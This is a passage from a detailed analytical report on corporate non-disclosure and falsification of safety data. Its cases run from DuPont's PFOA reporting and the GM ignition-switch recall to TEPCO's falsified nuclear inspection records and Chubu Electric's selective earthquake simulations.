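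More unreported data emerged after the complaint, and the case grew to eight counts.

| Evidence | Date of the data | How the EPA got it | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFOA passing from pregnant workers to their babies | 1981 | Bilott, March 2001 | 2 |
| PFOA in drinking water near the plant | 1984–1991 | Bilott, March 2001 | 1 |
| PFOA in the blood of 12 residents | 2004 | Bilott, September 2004 | 1 |
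| PFOA in the blood of 10 other residents | 2002 | DuPont, December 2004 | 1 |
| Rats inhaling three related chemicals | 1997 | DuPont, during settlement talks | 3 |

The 12 residents had between 15.7 and 128 ppb of PFOA in their blood, compared with an average of about 5 ppb in the general population. DuPont had received those results within a month of the complaint. The EPA calculated that the report was already ten days late when Bilott sent the results himself.

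### How large was the penalty?

The EPA calculated a theoretical maximum fine of $183.8 million just for DuPont's failure to report the 1981 data, based on $25,000 a day for 5,709 days and $27,500 a day for another 1,495. In December 2005, the company settled all eight counts by agreeing to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. Most of the project money went toward research on whether DuPont's products break down into PFOA, and the rest toward safer chemistry teaching in local schools.

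The EPA had reasons to accept so much less. No judge had ever imposed the full daily maximum under Section 8(e). The maximum for the 1981 data would have fallen to $6.1 million if the judge had decided that DuPont's silence did not directly disrupt the agency's work, or to $16.6 million if the judge had counted only the five years before the complaint. The judge might also have found that the EPA had sued too late to collect anything.

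Still, the penalty was small for nearly 20 years of silence. Even if all of it had been for the 1981 data, it would have come to about $1,400 a day. The EPA added nothing to recover DuPont's financial gain, because it calculated, by its usual methods for reporting violations, that the gain was much smaller than the penalty. That makes sense if DuPont saved only the cost of preparing a report, which the agency now puts at about $5,000, but the chance to keep making Teflon without closer scrutiny of PFOA was worth more. According to EWG, the EPA said in its complaint that its work on the chemical's risks "might have been more expeditious" if DuPont had submitted the data in 1981.

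The residents' lawsuit cost DuPont far more than its EPA settlement. The company set aside $108 million for the lawsuit and agreed to pay for medical monitoring that could cost up to $235 million, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *DuPont fined $16.5 million by the EPA*.

Nobody has shown why DuPont kept quiet. In 2003, the Environmental Working Group said it suspected, but could not prove, that the company wanted to protect its "highly profitable" Teflon business. DuPont admitted no liability.

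The penalty was nevertheless the largest the EPA had ever obtained without going to court, and more than ten times its previous record under Section 8(e). The agency said that companies submitted significantly more reports after it filed the complaint. Enforcement probably encouraged reporting, at least for a while, although companies could also have been responding to the guidance the EPA issued in 2003.

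### Late reports from 3M and 123 other settlements

Like DuPont, many companies had old studies they had not reported. In February 1991, the EPA offered a partial amnesty. Companies could search their files and hand over studies they should have reported, paying a fixed penalty for each one, up to an overall limit. Several companies paid $1 million. By 1996, the EPA had settled with 123 companies. By December 2025, the agency had received 25,222 initial notices under Section 8(e), but that total combines the amnesty reports with ordinary ones, so it does not show how many were late.

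DuPont joined the amnesty in July 1991 and settled in October 1996 without handing over the 1981 results, though it could have done so on favorable terms. Perhaps the people who searched its files missed the study or thought it did not qualify. An amnesty that relies on companies to judge their own files will miss the studies that they misjudge or want to hide.

3M, whose notice had preceded DuPont's pregnancy study, also reported some risks late. In April 2006 it paid $1.5 million to settle violations that it had voluntarily disclosed, according to EPA's *3M Company Settlement* (2006). Nexreg's *3M agrees to pay EPA $1.5M in chemical case* lists 244 violations, including late reports of substantial risk and failures to notify the agency about new chemicals. The settlement averaged about $6,100 per violation. The EPA already had some of the evidence. The agreement covered 31 studies that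 3M had asked the agency in 2000 to move into its Section 8(e) files, according to an EPA note in ToxicDocs.

### Do the reports reach the public?

For about three years from January 2019, the EPA published almost none of the reports that companies sent it. It had posted 481 in 2017, according to The Intercept's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* (2021). PEER (Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility), a group that represents government whistleblowers, counted one report posted in that period, and the EPA counted two. PEER also said that the agency had stopped adding reports to an easily searchable internal database, so its own scientists had trouble using them in risk assessments.

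The EPA said it stopped posting the reports because the employee who posted them had retired and the law did not require the agency to keep the website up to date, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Stops Posting ‘Critically Important’ Chemical Risk Data* (2021). To see the reports right away, people had to visit the agency's headquarters in Washington.

PEER sued in January 2022. The EPA resumed posting on January 25 (EPA, 2022) and blamed the lapse on a lack of resources. PEER said more than 1,300 reports had accumulated by then. The agency now uploads each notice to its public database, ChemView, if the company has not claimed any of it as confidential.

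The EPA examines most reports only briefly. From 2022 to 2024, it received an average of 552 a year from about 35 companies, and it estimates that an employee spends about seven hours on each electronic report. That is roughly the work of two full-time people. The initial screening is not a risk assessment and does not take into account other toxicity data on the chemical.

### Pesticide studies that Europe did not get

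The EPA had no outside list against which to check DuPont's reports. Pesticides are a rare case where such a check is possible, because companies often apply to sell the same product in several places. *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides* (Mie and Rudén, 2023) compared the developmental neurotoxicity studies that companies had sent to American and European authorities. In these studies, researchers give a chemical to pregnant and nursing rats and then examine the brains and behavior of the young.

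European Union law requires companies seeking approval for a pesticide to submit every safety study they have conducted or justify leaving one out. Mie and Rudén found 35 developmental neurotoxicity studies that companies had sent to the EPA for pesticides that also had a European application on file. Nine of the 35 (26 percent) were missing from the latest European application, and they could not find a justification for any of the omissions. Bayer had sponsored three of the nine, Syngenta three, and two Japanese companies one each. The sponsor of the ninth was unknown.

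| Effect of the missing study on European regulation | Studies | Pesticides |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a decision once regulators had it | 3 | Abamectin, ethoprophos, pymetrozine |
| Could change a safety limit or hazard rating | 4 | Fenamidone, fluazinam, glyphosate-trimesium, pyridaben |
| No effect | 1 | Fenamiphos |
| Unknown | 1 | Buprofezin |

The study of the insecticide abamectin had the clearest effect. In 2016, five companies applied to renew abamectin's approval without including Syngenta's study. Austria, which was reviewing the application, requested the study from Syngenta. It showed delayed sexual maturation in rats, and regulators lowered the safe limits for people. Exposure from some uses, such as spraying apples, could exceed the new limits, so regulators planned to restrict or end those uses.

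But the 26 percent figure does not mean that companies hid one study in four. Only five of the nine missing studies had a known sponsor among the companies that applied in Europe. The abamectin applicants may not have known about Syngenta's study. European authorities had already assessed the ethoprophos study in 2005, but it counts as missing because a different company left it out of the 2016 renewal application. Mie and Rudén did not assess the regulatory importance of the 26 disclosed studies, so they could not show that companies were more likely to leave out unfavorable results. The comparison could also miss studies that companies had kept from both authorities.

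In its 2012 European application for pymetrozine, Syngenta left out a study it had sponsored, which was completed in 2003. The EPA had found changes in the brains of young rats at every dose in that study.

The glyphosate case is more debatable. An earlier paper, *What you don't know can still hurt you* (Mie and Rudén, 2022), describes a 2001 Syngenta study which found that a form of the weedkiller affected the activity of young rats. Companies no longer sell that form, but the law still required them to submit the study or explain why they had not.

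Full access also matters because a company's laboratory and a regulator can interpret the same study differently. For six of the nine studies, Mie and Rudén could compare the highest doses that the laboratory and the regulator considered harmless to the young rats. In four of the six, the regulator's figure was lower.

Since March 2021, companies have had to notify the EU's food safety authority of new studies before starting them, but the rule does not cover older studies. Mie and Rudén knew of no case in which a European country had punished a company for withholding a study.

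### GSK's guilty plea over Avandia

American drug law has a much larger penalty for failing to report. In July 2012, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) agreed to plead guilty to failing to give the FDA safety data on its diabetes drug Avandia (rosiglitazone). According to the Justice Department's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*, between 2001 and 2007 GSK left data out of reports meant to help the FDA judge whether the drug was still safe. The missing data included two studies that GSK ran because European regulators were worried about the drug's effects on the heart.

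Starting in 2007, the FDA added two of its strongest warnings to Avandia's label, one about heart failure and one about heart attacks. GSK's guilty plea established that the company had omitted safety data from its reports to the FDA, but not that the FDA would have acted sooner if it had received the data.

The fine for this count was $242.6 million, about 24 times DuPont's penalty. The $3 billion total also covered illegal marketing and other claims involving several drugs. But the three criminal counts were misdemeanors, as Rx Compliance Report's *GSK's $3 Billion Settlement Reflects Continued Expansion In Scope Of Pharma Plea* (2012) notes.

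### Was the duty too vague?

GSK had to file its reports on a schedule, whatever the data showed, but under Section 8(e) a company must first decide whether a finding is serious enough to report. A DuPont spokesperson said the company had interpreted the requirements differently from the EPA, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005). The words "substantial risk" leave room for disagreement, and the EPA acknowledges that its guidance on them is not binding. EHS Daily Advisor (2015), a trade publication, reported that companies had sometimes failed to report when they should have because they misunderstood the rule.

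DuPont had a strong argument against a fine over the drinking water. On June 20, 1991, three days before DuPont found PFOA in the new well, the EPA suspended its guidance on when to report widespread contamination. It told companies to use "reasonable judgement" until it published a replacement, which it did not do until 2003. In the 1996 amnesty agreement, the EPA also promised not to seek Section 8(e) penalties over contamination data that predated the new guidance. DuPont argued that this promise covered its water results, and the EPA replied that it did not cover data from 1991 to 1996. The judge wrote that she was "having great difficulty making sense" of the agreement. DuPont might well have escaped any fine for the water, but the EPA had also said in 1991 that the duty to report continued, and the results still mattered to the people drinking the water.

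The same defense is much weaker for the 1981 data. DuPont called them "merely confirmatory", because the EPA already had similar results from animals, and said they were not conclusive evidence of a substantial risk. But results in rats don't always hold in people, so the EPA gives human data more weight. Evidence from women that a chemical crosses the placenta helps answer a question that animal studies leave open. The vagueness of "substantial risk" also doesn't explain why DuPont left the data out in 1997, when the EPA had asked for toxicological information in general.

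An uncertain finding may still be worth reporting because it can matter in combination with others. When European experts reviewed the pesticide pymetrozine, they found several minor effects on development that "considered individually, would probably not trigger classification". Taken together, the effects showed that pymetrozine could harm development, and the experts classified it as a suspected reproductive hazard. A company cannot know which of its weak findings will fit with evidence the regulator has from other sources.

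If companies had to report every weak finding, the extra reports might make the important ones harder to find. The EPA could not keep up with posting the reports it received in 2019. The agency already lets companies send information "for your information" when they do not think the law requires a report, but companies in doubt rarely use this option. The EPA received an average of five such submissions a year from 2022 to 2024.

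The EPA acknowledges that its guidance is out of date and planned to publish a new draft for comment in 2026. 3M and others had asked the agency to clarify, among other things, how much contamination a company must find before it has to report. That threshold was already unclear when DuPont tested the wells in 1991.

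## Why did early-warning reports miss the GM ignition switch?

American carmakers must report every claim that one of their vehicles killed or injured someone, whether or not they believe it. Unlike chemical companies, they don't have to judge whether a risk is "substantial". Even so, General Motors (GM) sold small cars for years with an ignition switch that could cut power to the engine and the airbags. The US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), did not link the switch to airbag failures until GM announced a recall in February 2014. By then GM had sent the agency about 2,000 death and injury reports on those cars.

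### The tires that led to the law

Congress created the reporting system after Firestone recalled 14.4 million tires in August 2000, following reports of treads coming apart on the road. According to Bass and Thompson's *Firestone Tire Recall*, a report for Congress, NHTSA learned of 148 deaths, most of them in Ford Explorers and other sport utility vehicles.

Firestone had the best evidence that its tires were failing. The consumer group Public Citizen said the company's claims and warranty data had pointed to the problem since 1997. One company chart showed tread separations on its Wilderness tire rising by 194 percent in 1999. Customers had filed at least 59 lawsuits by the end of that year, four months before NHTSA opened an investigation.

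By its own account, Ford knew less, because tire makers give their own warranties and the claims went to Firestone. In a statement that Just Auto printed, Ford said it had "virtually pried the claims data from Firestone's hands" a few days before the recall. But Ford's dealers in Saudi Arabia had already complained about the tires, and EBSCO's *Bridgestone/Firestone Announces Massive Recall* dates a recall there to July 1999. It also mentions press reports of a 1999 Ford memo suggesting that Firestone wanted to keep the Saudi problem secret. If those reports were accurate, Ford had reason to look harder a year earlier.

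NHTSA knew very little. In July 1998, Sam Boyden, a researcher at the insurer State Farm, emailed the agency about 20 tread failures dating back to 1992. NHTSA thanked him, according to a case study from Auburn University's Harbert College of Business. By February 2000 the agency had about 46 relevant complaints, according to BTW Media, which cites NHTSA's later account. Twenty cases over six years may not have looked alarming for tires sold by the million. Firestone's claims data would have looked alarming, but no rule required the companies to send such data to NHTSA or tell it about foreign recalls.

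### What carmakers must report

The TREAD Act of 2000 filled both gaps, and regular reporting began in 2003. Under NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting Regulations*, carmakers send the agency the first four items below. The fifth comes from an older requirement.

| What the carmaker sends | Form | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of death or injury | One entry per incident | Quarterly |
| Consumer complaints, warranty claims, property damage claims and field reports | Counts by type of component | Quarterly |
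| Field reports from anyone other than dealers | Copies | Quarterly |
| Recalls of similar vehicles abroad | Notice | Five days after the decision |
| A known safety defect | Notice that starts a recall | Five working days after the company determines that the defect affects safety |

Field reports are accounts of malfunctions that a carmaker receives from dealers, its own staff and others. Carmakers have 60 days after each quarter to file their early-warning reports, so a claim made on the first day of a quarter can take five months to reach NHTSA.

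Early-warning rules require companies to report raw claims and leave the conclusions to NHTSA. The five-day reporting deadline starts only when a company reaches its own conclusion, so the company can delay it by continuing to study the problem. Congress set no criminal penalty for missing the deadline.

The counts are imprecise because they group parts into broad categories. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, notes that the rule has 24 codes for a vehicle that may have more than 15,000 components. A carmaker could file a faulty airbag part inside a seat under airbags, seats or the electrical system. NHTSA also keeps some of the counts confidential automatically, according to its *Compendium for Motor Vehicles having an Annual Production of 500 or more*, so outsiders cannot search those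 counts for patterns the agency has missed.

### How the switch disabled the airbags

A small spring in GM's ignition switch pushed a plunger into a notch to hold the key in the "run" position. GM's specification required a twisting force of at least 15 newton-centimeters to move the key to "accessory", which turns off the engine. In February 2002 the supplier, Delphi, reported that the version meant for production needed only 9.5, according to a letter it later sent to the U.S. Senate. The GM engineer in charge, Ray DeGiorgio, wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and told Delphi to carry on.

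Delphi had warned that stronger springs might crack or wear out other parts, and GM wanted a key that turned smoothly because customers had complained that earlier switches felt poorly made. Price was not the reason for GM's choice, since in 2006 the spring it had chosen cost 3.02 cents and a longer one cost 2.25 cents.

The switch had so little resistance that a driver's knee or a heavy key ring could knock the key out of position on the highway. The engine then stopped, and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. The airbag computer also lost power, so the airbags could fail to inflate in a crash.

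GM treated the fault as a nuisance. In March 2005 it closed an engineering inquiry without action because no fix offered "an acceptable business case". It rejected even a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. The engineers were not thinking about airbags, although some GM employees had understood since 2001 that the airbags needed the power the faulty switch could cut. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014), the company's internal investigation, describes how the switch also went to a committee of engineers from across the vehicle who were supposed to notice when a problem in one system affected another.

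### What GM knew and what NHTSA received

In a statement of facts attached to the Justice Department's *Verified Complaint* (2015), GM admitted what its staff had known. The table compares those admissions with the evidence the inspector general found in NHTSA's files.

| Date | Inside GM | At NHTSA |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Two safety executives found that a knee could turn off a Chevrolet Cobalt. | A customer sent a copy of her letter to GM about the same fault, calling it "a safety/recall issue if there ever was one". |
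| 2007 | An engineer began tracking Cobalt crashes in which the airbags failed. | GM sent a state trooper's report linking the switch to the airbags. |
| 2009 | A supplier reported that loss of power might explain a fatal crash. | The agency investigated a third fatal Cobalt crash with the switch in "accessory" but did not follow up. |
| 2011 | Lawyers pressed the engineers to investigate. | The Cobalt ranked second of 22 vehicles for injuries in an analysis of airbag problems. |
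| Spring 2012 | Engineers traced the airbag failures to the switch. | GM did not tell the agency. |
| July 2013 | Outside lawyers warned that a jury would find the switch defective. | An official accused GM of being "slow to communicate" about other defects. |
| February 2014 | GM recalled the cars. | The agency learned the cause. |

GM's engineers worked out the cause late, partly because DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch in April 2006 without changing the part number, so nobody could tell the old and new switches apart from the outside. In March 2012, GM engineers at a salvage yard noticed how easily a Cobalt's key turned and measured the force with a fishing scale, but they could not explain why only the older cars had the problem. In April 2013, a lawyer for the family of a woman killed in Georgia showed DeGiorgio X-rays of the two switches, and he denied knowing of any change. The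 next day he took two switches apart and saw the difference. GM settled the case for $5 million.

GM still waited until January 31, 2014, to decide on a recall. Some managers did not want to announce a defect before they had parts and a full explanation. Their worry about customers was reasonable, but GM took about 20 months to report the defect when the law required it to do so within five working days.

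### How GM described the crashes

GM filed three accounts of the same fault under three different codes. It put an employee's 2005 report of a stalled Cobalt under "Engine and Engine Cooling", a 2007 report on a Pontiac under "Electrical", and a bulletin to dealers under "Steering". For a Wisconsin crash that killed two teenagers, GM reported that none of the listed components was involved, although the trooper had blamed the switch in a report in the same file.

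Inconsistent coding is weak evidence of concealment. The early-warning rule had no code for ignition switches, and NHTSA routinely refused carmakers' requests for guidance on codes. The agency's own contractors classified one complaint about the switch under headlights.

The bulletin to dealers is stronger evidence. An early version told dealers that the fault could cause stalls. A senior manager had the word "stall" removed from the next version to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention, though he knew that customers would use that word. A dealer who searched for "stall" would not have found the bulletin. Only about 430 customers received the key insert it offered.

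GM was also evasive when NHTSA asked about particular deaths. The Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, found that the agency had sent inquiries on 17 of 19 death claims involving two GM models between 2004 and 2007 (*CAS Reveals Internal NHTSA Files on Cobalt Ignition Airbag Defect*, 2014). But the letters asked for GM's view of the cause only "at your option". When NHTSA (2007) asked about the Wisconsin crash, GM answered that it had not assessed the cause, and an agency analyst copied that answer into the file.

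At least one such answer seems to have been untrue. GM told NHTSA that it had not assessed a 2004 crash in Texas that killed Gene Erickson. Bend Bulletin's *Documents show GM as evasive* (2014), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that a GM engineer had concluded a month before that reply that the car had most likely lost power. The driver, Candice Anderson, had pleaded guilty to criminally negligent homicide. GM also cited attorney-client privilege, which may protect a lawyer's file but does not justify denying that an assessment exists.

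### What NHTSA's staff overlooked

By mid-2007, NHTSA had most of the information it needed to identify the defect. The Wisconsin trooper had found five complaints on its website about Cobalts turning off while moving. Two NHTSA employees reviewed his report, but neither recorded his conclusion about the switch. One noted that the switch had been in "accessory" but blamed the airbag failure on the delay between the car's first and last impacts. In April 2007, NHTSA's crash investigators also named the switch as a possible cause. They said they sent their report to the defects office, but officials there said their staff never reviewed it.

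That September a staff member proposed an investigation, citing 29 crashes and four deaths. A panel rejected the proposal in November without recording its reasons. Staff later said the panel had blamed unbuckled drivers and cars leaving the road. The enforcement chief, who had missed the meeting, wrote that the issue "looks like one we want to jump on". The panel wanted someone to monitor the issue, but the person responsible left in 2008 and nobody took over.

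One argument against investigating was that the cars drew airbag complaints at about the same rate as similar models. This was a fair point, but complaints were the wrong measure. In the 2011 analysis, the Cobalt ranked 15th for complaints but fourth for deaths and second for injuries. The early-warning data therefore contained a signal that the complaints lacked, although it did not prove a defect, because a popular car will rank high on any simple count.

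The office was also short of people and skills. In 2014 one employee did the initial screening of about 330 complaints a day in roughly half his working time, or about 45 seconds each. Three staff members who screened airbag problems had no airbag training. Starting in 2012, GM sent many of its documents in a newer Microsoft Word format that NHTSA's software could not read. Staff looked at only one of 13 possibly relevant field reports on the Cobalt and did not notice the file format problem until after the recall.

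### Was it a cover-up?

Valukas found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up, according to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014). He blamed an "astonishing number of committees" in which nobody could identify who made the decisions. GM dismissed 15 employees. But Valukas was no more independent than the law firm that cleared Merck's managers over Vioxx. When GM settled with prosecutors, they addressed their letter to him as one of the company's lawyers. The Center for Auto Safety (2014) also complained that he did not examine how GM handled its early-warning death reports.

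GM admitted more damaging facts to prosecutors, including that the word "stall" was removed deliberately and that two presentations to NHTSA, in October 2012 and November 2013, praised GM's recall process while some of its staff knew about the switch. In September 2015, the company forfeited $900 million, and prosecutors agreed to defer charges of concealing the defect and defrauding customers. The year before, GM had paid NHTSA $35 million, the legal maximum, for reporting the defect late.

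GM acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have kept the airbags from inflating. By June 2015, a compensation fund it set up under an outside administrator had approved 114 death claims. The true number is uncertain because many of the crashes were years old and some cars could not record data after losing power.

### Honda's missing claims

Honda reported to NHTSA only about 39 percent of the death and injury claims it should have reported between July 2003 and June 2014. It reported 1,114 claims (Americus Times-Recorder's *U.S. regulators hit Honda with record fine of $70 million*) and failed to report 1,729, according to Nawaguna (2015). Eight of the missing cases involved ruptures of Takata airbags, which carmakers later recalled in huge numbers.

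Honda agreed to pay $70 million in January 2015, half for the death and injury claims it had not reported and half for missing warranty data and other reports. Each half was the most Congress allowed. The first works out to about $20,000 per unreported claim.

NHTSA had missed an early chance to catch this. The inspector general describes a carmaker, unnamed but evidently Honda, whose reports looked inconsistent to agency staff in late 2011 or early 2012. They called the company but never got a full explanation, and they took no action until it reported itself in 2014. The agency had the power to inspect carmakers' records but had never used it. The head of the defects office said it relied on the "honor system".

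### Withheld or unread?

The main failure in Honda's case was withholding information, though NHTSA could have uncovered this years earlier. The GM case had more to do with reports that nobody analyzed properly. By the time GM's staff identified the cause in the spring of 2012, 14 of the 15 deaths that the company acknowledges had already happened, so meeting the five-day reporting deadline could have prevented at most one of them. It would also have warned the roughly 800 people who bought used cars that GM had certified as safe.

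A proper investigation in November 2007 might have saved lives. GM admitted that later crashes killed six people in cars whose airbags failed, although a recall would have come too late for some of them, and not every owner responds to one. NHTSA said it lacked the data to open an investigation in 2007 and 2010. House committee staff concluded that the agency had "ample information" by 2007, as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US House of Representatives Energy and Commerce Committee review* (2014). The trooper's report supports the staff's conclusion.

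GM still made the agency's mistake more likely by obscuring the stalls and declining to explain crashes. The inspector general did not examine whether GM had disclosed everything, so the audit probably understates the company's share of the blame. GM also made the most harmful decision when it rejected a cheap fix in 2005. Better reporting might not have changed that decision, because GM's engineers did not yet see the danger.

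### What has changed since

NHTSA accepted all 17 of the inspector general's recommendations. It began keeping records of its panel's decisions and bringing crash investigators to the panel's meetings. But a follow-up audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) found that the defects office had not carried out its training plan. Congress tripled the maximum penalty to $105 million in a 2015 transportation law.

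The reporting system has changed little. In August 2026, NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting* page still listed quarterly counts and claims. The agency now also requires faster reports of crashes involving automated cars, but the robotaxi company Cruise did not disclose in a 2023 report that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

NHTSA has considered requiring carmakers to attach all field reports and crash-recorder data to each death or injury claim. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, objected that the agency had not weighed the added burden against the practical use. This is a fair objection to collecting more counts, given how little NHTSA did with the reports it already had. It is less persuasive for crash-recorder data, because repeated records of fatal crashes with the switch in "accessory" would have been hard to overlook.

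## What happens when nuclear inspection data are hidden or falsified?

Nuclear regulators have more power than the agencies that oversee chemicals or cars. They license every plant, send inspectors into it and can order it to shut down. But most of what they know about a reactor's condition comes from the company that runs it.

The most important parts of a reactor are hard to see. Cracks form in steel inside the reactor vessel, which is intensely radioactive and full of water, so specialists look for them with remote cameras and ultrasound while the reactor is shut down for refueling. The company that runs the plant hires the specialists and keeps the records. In Japan in the 1990s, government inspectors attended regular inspections of critical equipment, but companies checked many other parts in voluntary inspections, and the government learned those results only if the companies reported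 them.

Regulators also can't read everything. In early 2026 Chubu Electric, a utility in central Japan, checked about 44,000 pages of review documents and 78,000 pages of supporting evidence for the safety review of a single reactor. At a minute a page, one person would need about eight months to read the evidence alone.

### The cracks at Tokyo Electric

On August 29, 2002, Japan's nuclear regulator announced that Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the country's largest utility, had falsified inspection records since the late 1980s. TEPCO had listed 29 suspect records on 13 reactors at three plants, according to The Japan Times' *Koizumi Hiranuma blast Tepco over alleged nuclear hazard coverup* (2002), though the trade magazine Modern Power Systems counted eight reactors. Most cases involved cracks in the core shroud, a steel cylinder around the reactor core that directs the flow of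 cooling water.

Some of this was selective reporting. In its case-by-case account, TEPCO admitted that in 1994 it had seen signs of cracks in the shroud of Unit 2 at its Fukushima Daini plant and had not mentioned them. At the Fukushima Daiichi plant, it found cracks in the cover of an access hole in 1991 and made a temporary repair but concealed the cracks.

Other cases involved falsification. TEPCO had repaired a steam dryer, which removes moisture from the steam, in both 1993 and 1995. It asked its contractor, General Electric (GE), for data sheets that falsely dated the welds to 1995. TEPCO's managers also pressed GE's inspectors to delete information about cracks, according to The Japan Times' *Tepco in house probe reveals division chiefs coverup role* (2002).

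The cracks in TEPCO's equipment came to light because of an insider, rather than through lawsuits like those that opened Merck's and DuPont's files. Kei Sugaoka, an inspector for GE, examined the steam dryer at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1 in 1989. He later told reporters that he had filmed cracks in it and that GE had cut them from the video at TEPCO's request. GE laid him off in 1998, and he wrote to the Japanese government in 2000, in July according to a critical press release posted on Scoop.

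The regulator took two years to tell the public. Sources in Modern Power Systems' *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal* say it first asked TEPCO to investigate, and could not confirm the allegations because TEPCO had destroyed inspection records and repaired the equipment. A TEPCO chronology shows that the regulator was still asking about only two cases in September 2001. It then asked GE for details, and in May 2002 GE told TEPCO that there might be 24 more cases. Investigators could now compare GE's records with TEPCO's.

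Missing records explain some of the delay. But the agency had also given Sugaoka's name to TEPCO despite a new law protecting whistleblowers, The New York Times reported in 2011. Meanwhile, the reactors kept running with cracks that the agency had not assessed.

TEPCO's president, Nobuya Minami, resigned along with other senior figures. That autumn investigators found that TEPCO had faked a test at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1 of whether the containment, the structure meant to hold in radioactive gas after an accident, was airtight. Staff faked the test during a regular inspection, which government inspectors also attend. *Tepco reactor faces one-year suspension* reports that the authorities considered this more serious than hiding the results of voluntary checks. They shut the reactor for a year. By mid-April 2003 all 17 of TEPCO's reactors were offline for inspection, and Tokyo risked a power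 shortage that summer.

### Did the rules encourage concealment?

One explanation for the scandal is that Japan's rules required reactors in service to be as free of flaws as new ones and gave no official method for deciding whether a crack was harmless. Companies had a reason not to report small cracks, because doing so could lead to a long shutdown for repairs their engineers thought unnecessary.

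There is good evidence for this. Other companies under the same rules also had unreported cracks, including Chubu Electric, Tohoku Electric and Japan Atomic Power. Some of the cracks were tolerable. In 2003 the regulator concluded that a cracked shroud at Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant would not be a safety hazard for five years, even if the cracks kept growing, according to The Japan Times' *Agency admits errors in reactor inspections* (2003). The government accepted much of the argument. That year it introduced a procedure that lets a company keep running a reactor with a harmless crack, and it made the previously voluntary inspections mandatory.

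But the rules on cracks do not explain the faked airtightness test. Regulators allow a containment to leak a little, so it does not have to be perfect to pass. TEPCO also faked the operation of an emergency cooling pump that had failed during a government inspection in 1992, as the company later admitted in Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at n plants*. No sensible rule would tolerate a broken emergency pump. (Both events came before the 2003 reform, so they do not show that it failed.)

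The explanation also does not excuse hiding the cracks. TEPCO's engineers may have been right that most of them were harmless, but nobody outside the company could check. The regulator's own inspectors had seen streaky patterns in 2001 and failed to recognize them as cracks, which is a reason for more people to look at the evidence.

A broader and more defensible argument is that staff are tempted to hide results that would keep a reactor shut, whatever rule requires the shutdown.

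### Three cases outside Japan

The temptation exists in other countries as well, and so does plain carelessness.

| Case | What happened | Form | Who found it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, Ohio, 2001–2002 | The operator gave the regulator incomplete accounts of its inspections | Selection, with some false statements | Repair workers found the damage, and federal investigators examined the statements | About $33 million in penalties and a two-year shutdown |
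| British Nuclear Fuels, 1999 | Workers invented measurements of fuel pellets | Falsification | The company's quality-control staff | £40 million to a Japanese customer, and the chief executive's job |
| South Korea, 2012–2013 | Suppliers forged certificates for parts | Falsification | An informant, in the 2013 case | Several reactors shut for months, and 100 people indicted |

In August 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked plants about cracks in the nozzles that pass through the reactor's lid. It wanted the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant, wanted to wait for its refueling shutdown in the spring. It described its past inspections of the lid without making clear that boric acid deposits from leaking cooling water had hidden much of the surface.

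The NRC let the plant run until mid-February. In March, workers found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back the high-pressure water. FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted in 2006 that employees had knowingly misled the NRC, so the case involved deception as well as omission.

American rules already let companies keep reactors running with many kinds of cracks after assessing them, but prohibited any leak through the reactor's pressure boundary. The more obvious motive was to avoid an early shutdown. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had agreed to the delay largely to spare the company the expense.

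At British Nuclear Fuels' Sellafield site, a machine measured the diameter of every pellet of mixed uranium and plutonium fuel, and workers were supposed to remeasure a sample as a check. Some copied figures from earlier batches instead. Copying is one of the easier kinds of falsification to detect, because real measurements of different pellets almost never repeat in the same order. British inspectors blamed tedious work and poor supervision, and judged the fuel safe because the machine's measurements were sound. The company at first said that fuel already on its way to Japan was unaffected, then had to admit that this was wrong. The customer rejected the fuel, and the company had to ship it back.

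In South Korea, the plant operator was partly a victim of the falsification. In November 2012 the government announced that eight suppliers had forged 60 certificates covering more than 7,000 parts, such as fuses and switches. Parts with forged certificates may work well, but the operator couldn't tell whether they did, so it had to replace or recheck them. In a worse case in 2013, safety cables had failed a test of whether they would work in an accident, but the test report showed that they had passed. Prosecutors also charged people at the state-owned companies that bought the equipment.

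### How Chubu Electric chose its earthquakes

Japan's latest case concerns calculations instead of inspections. Chubu Electric's only nuclear plant, Hamaoka, is on the coast about 200 kilometers west of Tokyo, where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. The company shut it at the government's request after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. To restart Units 3 and 4, it had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might face and satisfy the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which replaced TEPCO's old regulator in 2012. A plant must be able to withstand the estimated shaking, so a lower estimate makes approval easier.

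Shaking depends partly on chance details of how a fault breaks, so engineers simulate the same earthquake repeatedly with different random numbers. Chubu Electric told the NRA in January 2019 that it ran 20 simulations for each case, averaged them and used the one closest to the average, which it called the representative wave. The review relied on 225 of these waves.

Chubu Electric had actually used two other methods, which it described in its March 2026 *Report on Inappropriateness in the Formulation of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*.

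Staff were using the first method by 2012. They had the contractor produce many sets of 20 simulations, for example 100 sets, each with its own representative wave. They then chose one set and did not mention the others, which left them free to pick a favorable result. The lowest of 100 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. If the strength of the representative wave had a standard deviation of 4 percent from set to set, always choosing the weakest would understate the shaking by about 10 percent. The 4 percent is only an illustration, because the contractor's reports left out the waves that staff did not choose.

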